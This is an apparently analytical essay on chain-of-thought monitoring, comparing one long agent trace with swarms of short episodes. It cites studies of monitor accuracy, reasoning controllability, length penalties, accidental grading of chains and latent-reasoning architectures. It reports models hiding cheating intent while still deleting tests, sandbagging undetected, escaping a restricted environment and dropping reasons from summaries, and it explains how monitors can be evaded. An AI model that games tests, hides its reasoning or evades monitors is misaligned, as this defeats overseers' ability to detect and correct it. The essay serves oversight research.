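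SwarmBench is a poor test of splitting work because the orchestrator could delegate to several other models and was not allowed to solve the tasks itself, so its gains may come partly from the other models. Gao and colleagues ran 400 problems across eight types of task. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 worked both alone and as an orchestrator, and it scored higher as an orchestrator on six of the eight. Its largest gain, from 16.1 to 40.4, was on questions about collections of documents averaging over 200,000 tokens. Its score fell from 40.1 to 34.3 on a task that involved finding and downloading the right files.

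Combining the subagents' results was the weakest part of orchestration across the models Gao and colleagues tested, as graded by a language model. Overseers need to check this step too, because a reviewer could approve every short episode and still miss an error in how the orchestrator combined the answers.

Diminishing returns also increase the amount of text to monitor. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol swarms grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. If that held for 1,000 agents, they would finish 32 to 126 times as fast as one agent but do 8 to 32 times as much work in total. A swarm that matched the result of a million-token trace might then write 8 to 32 million tokens, and someone would have to monitor all of them. The increase would be much smaller for the documentation task, where the agents have no reason to interfere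 with one another.

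## Whether longer reasoning reveals more to a monitor

Much of the case for monitoring one long trace depends on longer reasoning revealing more to a monitor. But length can separately affect how much relevant evidence the text contains, how well a monitor finds it, and how much the model can control what it writes.

Suppose an agent preparing a company's accounts has moved a loss into the following year to improve this year's results. A longer chain of thought gives the agent more chances to mention the loss, but it also gives the monitor more ordinary bookkeeping to read before reaching any mention. If the agent is trying to hide the loss, it also has to avoid mentioning it for longer.

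The first two effects compete, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose each 1,000-token stretch of a misbehaving model's reasoning has a 1% chance of containing an open admission, independently of the other stretches. A hundred stretches then have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the million-token trace, with its thousand stretches, has a chance above 99.99%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent stretches, an innocent million-token trace has a 63% chance of setting off at least one.

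A thousand short episodes contain just as many stretches, so on these assumptions an admission is equally likely to appear in at least one of them. However, that admission is direct evidence of wrongdoing in only one episode and at most a clue about the other 999, whereas an admission in the long trace is direct evidence of wrongdoing in the only run.

### OpenAI's monitoring tests

The most direct measurements come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). In each test, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the testers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced Astra's answer. In others, it has to identify the steps Astra took to solve a problem, or it has to predict a property of the output, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task.

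The score depends on the share of true cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears. In the simplest version, it is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero.

Scores generally rose as reasoning chains got longer. Monitors that could read the chain did much better than monitors that had only the actions. Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain lengths, but the gap narrowed as chains lengthened. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra sometimes wrote little or no visible reasoning even at high effort.

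Longer reasoning helped on only some of the tests. On three, the gap between the two models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. The gap remained on two others, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions in health queries. In those two tests, the testers' change shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in the chain seemed unrelated to the change. A longer version of the same reason would not give the monitor any more evidence.

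Two further tests fit the idea that a model has trouble hiding reasoning it needs to write down. In one, OpenAI had Astra secretly solve mathematics problems while doing ordinary coding work. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with the full record always detected it. The monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, and it would not have such specific instructions for an unknown kind of misbehaviour. In the other test, OpenAI told Astra to break out of a restricted environment without being caught. A monitor reading only the chain of thought missed this less often at higher reasoning effort, perhaps because Astra had more chances to reveal what it was doing.

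Monitoring worked much less well when the harmful part needed little writing. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading its chains of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Astra can also do more without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, under this condition, Astra has a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same success rate applied to problems that take people under four minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate its estimate.

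### How far a model can shape its chain of thought

Controllability is how often a model can alter its chain of thought as instructed. High controllability makes the chain of thought weaker evidence for a monitor, because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to make it misleading.

In March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure how well a model can control its chain of thought. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software repair, with one instruction about how to write that chain. The model may have to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains that follow the instruction.

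OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on control of their reasoning. Their reasoning often included a statement that they were breaking the instruction, but they continued to break it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

Scores fell when the models reasoned for longer. The scoring would produce some of that fall even if the models' control over each sentence stayed the same. A model that keeps to a rule in 99% of its sentences complies throughout a 10-sentence chain about 90% of the time, but throughout a 200-sentence chain only about 13% of the time. The same compounding would work against an agent trying not to mention a hidden loss for 200 sentences, so the fall is still good news for monitoring. It's less reassuring if one well-placed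 false sentence could mislead the monitor.

Long reasoning seems to make models worse at following instructions more generally. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, by Fu, Li and colleagues, tested how well models followed instructions while solving mathematics problems. Training for long reasoning often made them less likely to comply, especially as the text grew longer. This may help an overseer when a model has been told to disguise its reasoning, but not when it has been told to stay out of the production database.

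OpenAI's reassuring result did not hold for long. On CoT-Control's question-answering tasks, Astra controlled 60.9% of its chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. In chains of that length, GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control, so an overall average would make a model that writes less look better at controlling its reasoning. The 60.9% is therefore not directly comparable with the 15.4% from March. In the AI Security Institute's own test, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. The institute also found that control fell considerably over longer reasoning.

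In the million-token example, each episode is 1,000 tokens long, in the middle of OpenAI's range. If the result for exam questions carried over to agents' work, Astra could follow an instruction about how to write its reasoning in about six episodes out of ten. The rate for the long trace is unknown because exam questions don't take a million tokens to answer. It would presumably be lower, but OpenAI notes that Astra can now write very long chains under complicated constraints.

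A high controllability score does not necessarily mean that a model is hard to monitor. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) compared the two properties across 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. When the monitor had to identify the physics theorems a model had used, models that were better at adding text or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74). Models that were better at leaving out a given word tended to be harder to monitor (correlation of −0.55). The pattern was weaker or absent on several other tests, and 12 models are too few to establish it. Still, leaving things out is closer to what a model would do to conceal something, and a controllability score averaged over all the instructions hides the difference between these abilities.

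Van Deventer and colleagues also found a reason why the usual tests may understate models' control over their reasoning. Two of the open-weight models they studied began nearly every chain with the word "Okay", even when told not to. Many of the tasks impose a format from the first word, so a model can fail them because of how it habitually begins. Misleading a monitor halfway through a long trace would not require breaking that habit, so the scores are a less certain guide to how much control models have at that point.

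### Hints, biases and longer thinking

Before researchers measured controllability, they were asking whether models disclose what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

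Newer studies have not found a clear link in either direction. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between the length of a model's chains and how faithful they were about hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a model acknowledged a hint in its thinking but not in its answer, its chains were about as long as in other cases. This comparison is less certain for the longest chains because software limits cut some of them off.

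Which text the monitor could read mattered far more than how long it was. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A keyword search produced these figures, so they may include chains that mention a hint without admitting its influence. Even so, an auditor who read only the answers would have found no acknowledgment of the hint, however long the model had reasoned.

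A developer can also look for a disclosure by running a model several times instead of making it think for longer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) proposes a measure called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint that changed the answer. If *c* of *n* chains mention it, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. For example, if two of ten chains mention the hint, a reviewer who reads five at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one of them. Short episodes have an advantage here because repeating them takes little compute. But if the fourth run mentions the hint, that shows only that the hint can sway the model, not that it decided the first run, which may be the one the overseer is investigating.

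Longer thinking might also reduce the improper influence itself, leaving the monitor with less to find. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 30 management decisions covering six biases known from human psychology. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an arbitrary number. The bias score was how far a model's average answer moved between the versions, as a share of the answer scale.

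Kraishan tested seven models from four families in 12,350 calls. Where a reasoning model allowed it, the study requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. No model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned longer. Reasoning models scored 0.031 higher than their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, moved answers by 16% of the scale on average, and more thinking did not weaken it.

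The study measured answers rather than reasoning chains, so it leaves open whether a monitor would have noticed the influence. It also covered fairly short reasoning, up to about 3,400 tokens, but within that range an overseer could not rely on longer reasoning to remove the bias.

### Monitor accuracy as transcripts get longer

A monitor may do worse on a long transcript even when the evidence is as strong as in a short one. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested this by adding ordinary turns around the same evidence. The monitors were language models guarding a service that many customers share. They had to decide whether the assistant had given a customer his own data or somebody else's.

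Xu chose the data so that nobody could tell from one transcript whether the assistant had leaked another customer's data. If the assistant gives a customer a plausible delivery address, for example, nothing in the conversation shows whose address it is. The monitor therefore also received a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs. If the assistant's answer differed between them, it must have come from the other customer's data. Accuracy was the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved, so guessing would score 50%.

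With both runs and the rule, the monitors averaged 90.0% on sessions of a single exchange and 86.3% on sessions of 16 turns. As sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, five of the seven monitors stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, but the other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and ended little better than chance. Their results on short sessions did not predict this decline, so a developer would have to test its own monitor on transcripts as long as the ones it will read.

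All seven monitors were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The transcripts were synthetic and contained tool calls and results but no chain of thought. Even 64 turns is far fewer than the 2,000 tool calls a million-token trace might contain, so a monitor that performed well in this experiment could still fail on a trace that long.

Monitors that had only one transcript inevitably scored about 50% at every length. Asking them to imagine the second run did not help. For this kind of fault, another run helps a monitor more than any amount of extra text. A swarm does not necessarily include the run a monitor needs, because its episodes may all be on different tasks.

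### A fair test of length

Most comparisons of long and short chains also vary something else, such as task difficulty. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating on hard coding tasks, where chains average 20,000 tokens, and 50% on easy ones, where they average 500. A graph of all the results would show monitoring improving with length. But the cause may be that a model needs to write down its plan only on the hard tasks, in which case a chain twice as long on an easy task might reveal nothing more.

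A long chain can also be a sign that the model is confused. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), models were right more than 80% of the time when they used fewer than 256 tokens, and less than 30% of the time when they used over 1,024. The longer chains probably often came from confusion. A monitor looking for errors would find more in the long chains simply because they contained more.

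Comparisons between models have similar problems. Astra writes less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can also work out more without writing it down, and it phrases things differently. On one coding test, Astra was still harder to monitor when both models' reasoning was similarly short, partly because it described its workarounds in milder terms.

A fair test would keep the task, the model and the monitor fixed, and change only how long the model reasons. Testers would run each task many times and set the reasoning effort for each run at random. They would need some runs in which the model misbehaves and some in which it doesn't, and a way to tell them apart that does not rely on the chain of thought.

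They would also have to record how many tokens the model really used. Kraishan found that the requested limits were a poor guide:

| Model | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The figures are average thinking tokens per call. For GPT-5.1, three conditions that were meant to differ were practically the same. Testers could force a model to keep reasoning, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* cautions that this may push it outside what it learned in training, which might itself change its behaviour.

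Once testers have confirmed from the token counts that the settings changed the length of the runs, they should compare runs by assigned setting. Sorting them by length would bring back the earlier problem, since the longest runs at any setting may be those in which the model got stuck.

OpenAI's curves come fairly close to this design. Each point is one model at one effort setting, on a fixed set of tests and with the same monitor. But extra effort may also change how often a model misbehaves, or in what way, so the monitor may face different cases at each point. Testers could separate the effects of length with three measurements:

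- To measure the evidence, reviewers who already know what the model did look for a passage that gives it away. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers a cheaper proxy, though not one suited to models that are trying to evade a monitor.
- To measure detection, testers place the same incriminating passage in transcripts with different amounts of ordinary work around it, and give the monitor innocent transcripts of the same lengths.
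- To measure control, they instruct the model to write its reasoning in a certain way and count violations per 1,000 tokens as well as per chain.

To compare one long trace with many short episodes, testers need a task that a model can do either way, such as checking 1,000 pages of documentation. In one arrangement, a single run checks all the pages in order, and in the other, each page gets its own episode. In both, the testers put the same temptation, such as a failing example that the model could delete instead of fixing, on the same ten pages, and give the monitor the same amount of computation. They also have to allow the same number of false alarms per thousand pages. If they allowed the same rate per transcript, the monitor could raise a thousand times as many false alarms on the short episodes, and would probably catch more for that reason alone.

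## What pushes reasoning out of readable text

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor only while the model keeps writing its reasoning there, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it will. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt a task many times and makes whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If shorter or vaguer chains score better, the model will drift towards writing them.

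*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose readable reasoning. A developer might penalise thoughts that a monitor dislikes, or accidentally let a grader see the chain of thought. New architectures might let models reason without text. Training on answers might also change the chain of thought, since the same model writes both. The paper adds another cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developer wanted.

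### Charging for length

Long chains cost money and time, so developers often train models to reason briefly. The simplest way is to charge for each token:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ (lambda) is the price per token.

Suppose the length penalty λ is 0.0002 per token, and an agent that checks expense claims writes 1,000 tokens per claim and gets 90% of them right. Its average reward is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. It uses 150 of those tokens to explain that it is approving a doubtful dinner because the claimant is a senior manager. If it leaves out such explanations and its accuracy falls to 89%, its reward rises to 0.89 − 0.17 = 0.72. Training will favour the shorter chain, even though the agent still approves the dinner because of the manager's rank.

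A length penalty tends to remove text that a model writes out of habit and keep text that it needs for accuracy. Dropping a step raises the reward whenever the loss in accuracy is smaller than the gain from using fewer tokens, which here means less than 3 percentage points. Writing out a currency conversion may well improve accuracy enough to be kept, but admitting a bad reason rarely does.

The penalty per token has to be lower for longer tasks. At 0.0002 points per token, a million-token trace would lose 200 points, while a right answer earns only one. At a thousandth of that rate, the penalty for the 150-token explanation would be 0.00003 points, which is probably too small to affect training. But training also shapes general habits. A model that learned to cut 15% of its text, starting with its explanations, would reduce its penalty by 0.03 points both on a short episode at the higher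 rate and on a long trace at the lower one.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tested three kinds of length pressure on three small open-weight models. The first cut off any answer that ran past a fixed limit. The second put a target length in the prompt and penalised the model for going over or under it. The third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

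Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting. The faithfulness score measures how much a chain of thought improves other models' predictions of the trained model's answers, as a share of the largest possible improvement. For example, a chain that raised prediction accuracy from 60% to 72% would score 30%. Training Olmo3-7B with a target length shortened its chains by about 70% and cut its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But a different method shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

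Most of the loss came from less consistent answers rather than missing explanations. Before the training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and this was clear from its chains. Afterwards, glucose still appeared in its chains as the main factor, but the model predicted diabetes for only about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose, and for a quarter of those with normal levels. An overseer who had read one chain would have struggled to predict the model's answer for the next patient. This matters more for a thousand short episodes than for a single trace if she wants to judge the unread episodes by the ones she has read.

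Monitorability held up better. With chains up to 70% shorter, a monitor could still tell when a model had changed its answer to please the user. The monitor did worse on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular answer. At the tightest target length, 512 tokens, the monitoring score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the hint. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned it but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds, so the monitor had no reason to think the hint had affected the answer.

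These losses followed how much training had shortened the chains, not their final length. Olmo3-7B at the tightest limit wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B did under a milder method, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A 1,000-token episode is therefore more worrying if the same model used to need 4,000 tokens for the same work, but being short does not necessarily make it harder to monitor.

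Earlier experiments on length penalties had conflicting results. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training*, MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect on monitorability in 2025, though some of their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. The newer study covers single questions rather than agents that work for hours, so the effect on a million-token trace is still unknown.

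### Rewarding thoughts that look acceptable

Penalising bad plans in a chain of thought can train an agent to leave them out. Suppose an agent gets one point for passing a set of tests, and a grader deducts a point if the chain contains a plan to delete a test. If the agent can't solve the task honestly, it scores zero whether it tries and fails or writes down the plan and then deletes the test. It scores a full point if it deletes the test without mentioning it, so training will favour doing that.

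*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o detected cheating by a more capable coding agent much better from the agent's chain of thought than from its actions and outputs alone. When the researchers penalised the agent for showing intent to cheat in its chain of thought, it learned to hide that intent and continued to cheat.

This result conflicts with the advice to supervise a model's process rather than its outcomes, because scoring each step of a chain of thought rewards the model for writing steps that look good. A developer who wants to use the chain as evidence should score the model's actions and not its thoughts. She can still supervise work in small steps if the steps she scores are actions or finished pieces of work.

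Direct pressure probably acts faster on short episodes. If a grader scores each run once, a million tokens of short episodes yield a thousand scores, each tied to only 1,000 tokens, so training can fairly easily pick out a remark that lowers the score. A single trace of a million tokens yields only one score, which is a very weak signal about any single remark. This difference disappears if the developer grades the long trace in sections.

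### Chains that developers graded by accident

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some graders in its reinforcement learning had access to the chains of thought of the models they scored, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered the problem by running a new system that automatically detects such grading on past training runs.

OpenAI then checked whether the mistake had done any harm. Graders that could see the chain of thought agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders that could not see it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. In experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought, various amounts of training did not change the properties OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely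 to have substantially reduced monitorability.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, saw a draft of OpenAI's report before publication. Its reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

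The remaining concern is that the models may have learned to leave out rare remarks. OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out an effect on 1% of grades. Redwood calculated that OpenAI's training is so large that the total pressure might exceed that in almost all published experiments, even if the pressure was thousands of times weaker than deliberate grading. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the models had learned not to mention a desire for power or something similarly concerning. If so, their chains of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action under way, but OpenAI would have lost an early sign of the models' goals.

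Anthropic has accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error did this to about 8% of chains of thought during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains, mostly near the end of its training.

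Preventing accidental grading would not remove all the pressure. Redwood's reviewer notes that developers also train new models on text from older ones, so the new models could pick up a habit of leaving things out. Neither problem depends on whether the developer later runs the model once for three hours or a thousand times for ten seconds.

### Leaving the reward alone after a flag

OpenAI now tries to monitor training without teaching models to evade the monitor. NDTV Profit reports that, under a system the company described on 29 October 2026, an attempt flagged by a misalignment monitor keeps the same reward and stays in the training data. Investigations run separately, so training does not have to wait for them.

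Keeping the attempt in the training data matters as much as leaving its reward unchanged. Suppose a model cheats in 100 attempts and admits it in 60 of them. If OpenAI discarded those 60, training would reinforce only the 40 in which it didn't, and the model would learn to cheat without admitting it, even though nobody had lowered a reward.

The obvious drawback is that training keeps rewarding the 60 open cheats. A developer can repair the task so that cheating no longer works, but this also selects to some extent for cheating that the model doesn't mention, because the remaining loopholes will be the ones no model has admitted using. This effect is much slower than that of penalizing every flagged attempt, since it occurs only when someone changes a task.

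Another approach is to reward readable reasoning directly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that monitorability is something developers can train, even under pressure against the monitor. It proposes rewarding a chain for how much it tells a reader about the model's output beyond what the prompt already does. In symbols, this is I(O; Z | X), where O is the output, Z the chain and X the prompt. If Y is the property that the monitor cares about, such as whether the code tampers with a test, the quantity has two parts:

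I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is what the chain reveals about the property, and the second is what it reveals about everything else in the output. A model could raise the total by describing the layout of its code in detail without saying anything about the test. According to the paper, the method does not guarantee an improvement for any particular property, though none should get worse if training only adds information to the chain.

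### Reasoning that never becomes text

A developer who never penalises length or grades the chain of thought could still lose readable reasoning by changing the model's architecture. An ordinary transformer ends each forward pass with a vector of thousands of numbers, which the software uses to choose a single token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits of information back to the first layer.

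Hao and colleagues at Meta removed this bottleneck in a 2024 design called Coconut. Their model can feed the vector from the end of one forward pass directly into the start of the next, without choosing a token. After several of these steps, called continuous thoughts, it returns to writing text. With six continuous thoughts, the model reasons for six consecutive forward passes without producing anything a monitor can read.

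Looped models, such as the one Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, still generate tokens but run the same layers several times before each one. Two passes through 60 layers allow about as much hidden reasoning as one pass through 120. Some looped models can also vary the number of passes.

The full-bandwidth transformer, a newer design that Wang and colleagues described in 2026, writes ordinary tokens and also passes a vector of activations from each token to the next. A monitor would see what looked like a normal chain of thought, but the model could maintain a second line of reasoning alongside it throughout its context.

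Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations without a readable step, shows how much these designs differ. For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the activation vector, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies the formula to a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, treating the million-token trace as a single context.

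| Design | 1,000-token episode | 1,000,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 4,740 | 5,340 |
| The same layers looped twice | 9,480 | 10,680 |
| Activations carried forward at every token | 4.7 million | 5.3 billion |

Splitting the million tokens into a thousand episodes therefore barely limits hidden reasoning in an ordinary transformer. It may also produce pieces easy enough to solve without written reasoning, and this becomes more likely as models such as Astra solve harder problems without a chain of thought.

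The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers chain-of-thought monitoring most effective against harms that require complex reasoning (*Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). Dividing the work into many short episodes could therefore make monitoring less effective, because each episode might need only simple reasoning.

Short episodes limit hidden reasoning in a model that carries activations forward, because the activations disappear when each episode ends, but the limit is very loose. No open-weight chain-of-thought model that Sheffield and colleagues examined has a depth above 17,000, so even the 1,000-token episode in the table would allow about 280 times as much hidden serial reasoning as the deepest of these models.

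A shared memory can remove even this limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a memory that stores activations instead of text. One episode can read from it, reason further and write the result back for the next, so the hidden chain keeps growing. If the thousand episodes in the table used such a memory one after another, their combined depth would be 4.7 billion, close to the long trace's.

These figures depend on which intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if nobody can interpret the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if people can.

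Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned to use them by imitating human-made material and developers have not since added symbols without human meanings or retrained the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. This rule lets developers calculate the depth before training. But a chain of thought still counts as readable after reinforcement learning has garbled it or a length penalty has removed its explanations, so a low depth is no evidence that these pressures haven't affected a model's reasoning.

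Astra is an example of how hard it is for outsiders to separate the causes. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a report by The Information that the model uses looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, rather than to the architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that greater capability probably doesn't explain all of the drop, because it was larger than earlier trends suggested.

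Sheffield and colleagues think it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. That change would be small compared with the last row of the table. It would matter most for short tasks, where slightly more hidden computation can remove the need to write out reasoning.

### Summaries and messages

A model that reasons entirely in words can still lose its reasons when summaries replace parts of its trace. If the seven summaries in the million-token trace were 2,000 tokens each, they would each leave out more than 98% of the text they replaced.

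Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. Early on, it skips the backup because the deadline is close, and writes this down. The summary that later replaces this part of its context includes only the fact that preparation is complete. Three hundred thousand tokens later, the agent deletes the old database, with no sign in its context that this is dangerous. A monitor that reads only the current context can't see the danger either. The full log still contains the explanation, but a model that wanted to hide the skipped backup could write the same summary.

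NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's new monitoring covers its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding agents. An AI reviewer checks the work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises it. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can read the available transcripts from before and after each summary. This monitoring works equally well for a single long run and for a swarm of long-running agents.

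A thousand isolated short episodes need no summaries. If they pass work to one another, though, each message can leave out reasons, just as a summary can. If the first agent skips the backup and tells the second only that it can now delete the old database, the second agent's chain will show it following a reasonable instruction. A thousand episodes working in sequence would have 999 such handovers, compared with seven summaries in the long trace. A length penalty on messages would make this worse by encouraging agents to leave out reasons, which the recipient often doesn't need to carry out an instruction.

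As long as agents write their reasoning, summaries and messages in ordinary text, an investigator can still look for the missing reason in the original log. If they used activations instead, that log would be of little use. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Alex Mallen, who fears that swarms of models with latent reasoning might come to communicate in activations because it is more efficient, and that developers would then find it very hard to go back to text.

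### Pachocki's three reasons

OpenAI's main way of checking how its models' alignment generalises is to read their chains of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that if training rewards only outcomes and leaves the reasoning unsupervised, it gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad motive in its chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable. Pachocki still considers the method critical, but writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

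His first reason is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. This is especially a problem for a connected swarm, because its agents have to communicate to do their work. It is much the same for a single agent that spends three hours talking to users and calling tools, but less of a problem for an isolated episode that only corrects one page.

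Pachocki also observes that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. This is a greater concern for short episodes, because models have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer. The last reason is that better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, has made models much smarter without written reasoning. This also affects short episodes more, unless each contains a task hard enough to require a long chain of reasoning.

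Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. He hopes that OpenAI can learn how different training objectives affect the chain of thought, and that monitors that can read a model's activations can make up for some of what the text no longer reveals. In the meantime, he expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far developers trust their monitoring. In Astra's system card, OpenAI commits to accepting no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* criticizes the company because it has not said what the limit is.

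## What monitoring costs per token

A readable chain of thought helps an overseer only if a monitor reads it, which uses compute. Monitoring overhead is the monitor's compute as a percentage of the agent's compute. If an agent uses 100 hours of chip time and its monitor uses another 20, the overhead is 20%.

The cost per token depends mostly on how often the monitor rereads the same text, which depends on how thoroughly it searches for connections between distant parts of the record.

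### Reading the same text again

A language model monitor needs instructions on what to look for and how to report it. Suppose these take 2,000 tokens. A monitor that reads the million-token trace once, after the run ends, reads 1.002 million tokens. No other way of reading the whole trace uses fewer tokens, but the monitor has to fit all of it into its context and can't reach a verdict until the agent has finished.

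To find problems sooner, the developer could run the monitor every 10,000 tokens, or every 100 seconds at the example's speed. If the monitor starts from the beginning each time, it reads 10,000 tokens at the first check, 20,000 at the next, and a million at the last:

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50.5 million tokens

Repeating the instructions adds another 0.2 million. Checking twice as often would roughly double the total, and a trace twice as long would roughly quadruple it.

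The developer can avoid most of this by giving the monitor only the latest 10,000 tokens and a 1,000-token summary of everything before them. Including its instructions, the monitor then reads 13,000 tokens per check, or 1.3 million over a hundred checks.

Checking the thousand short episodes one at a time takes 3 million tokens, because the monitor reads 2,000 tokens of instructions with each 1,000-token episode. Checking them in batches of ten takes 1.2 million, because the monitor reads the instructions once per batch. Comparing every episode with every other means checking 499,500 pairs, which takes about 1 billion tokens before instructions and 2 billion with them. Comparing every group of three would take about 500 billion before instructions.

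Reading everything once therefore takes about the same amount of compute in both arrangements. Looking for connections takes a lot of compute in both, and at these settings an exhaustive search takes far more for the swarm.

Token counts are only a rough guide to compute. A monitor with a tenth as many active parameters as the agent needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, and a model can read existing text faster than it can write new text because it can process many tokens at once when reading. But a monitor usually has to write a verdict too. If each verdict takes 500 tokens, a thousand separate checks produce 500,000 tokens of verdicts, while a hundred batches with one verdict each produce 50,000.

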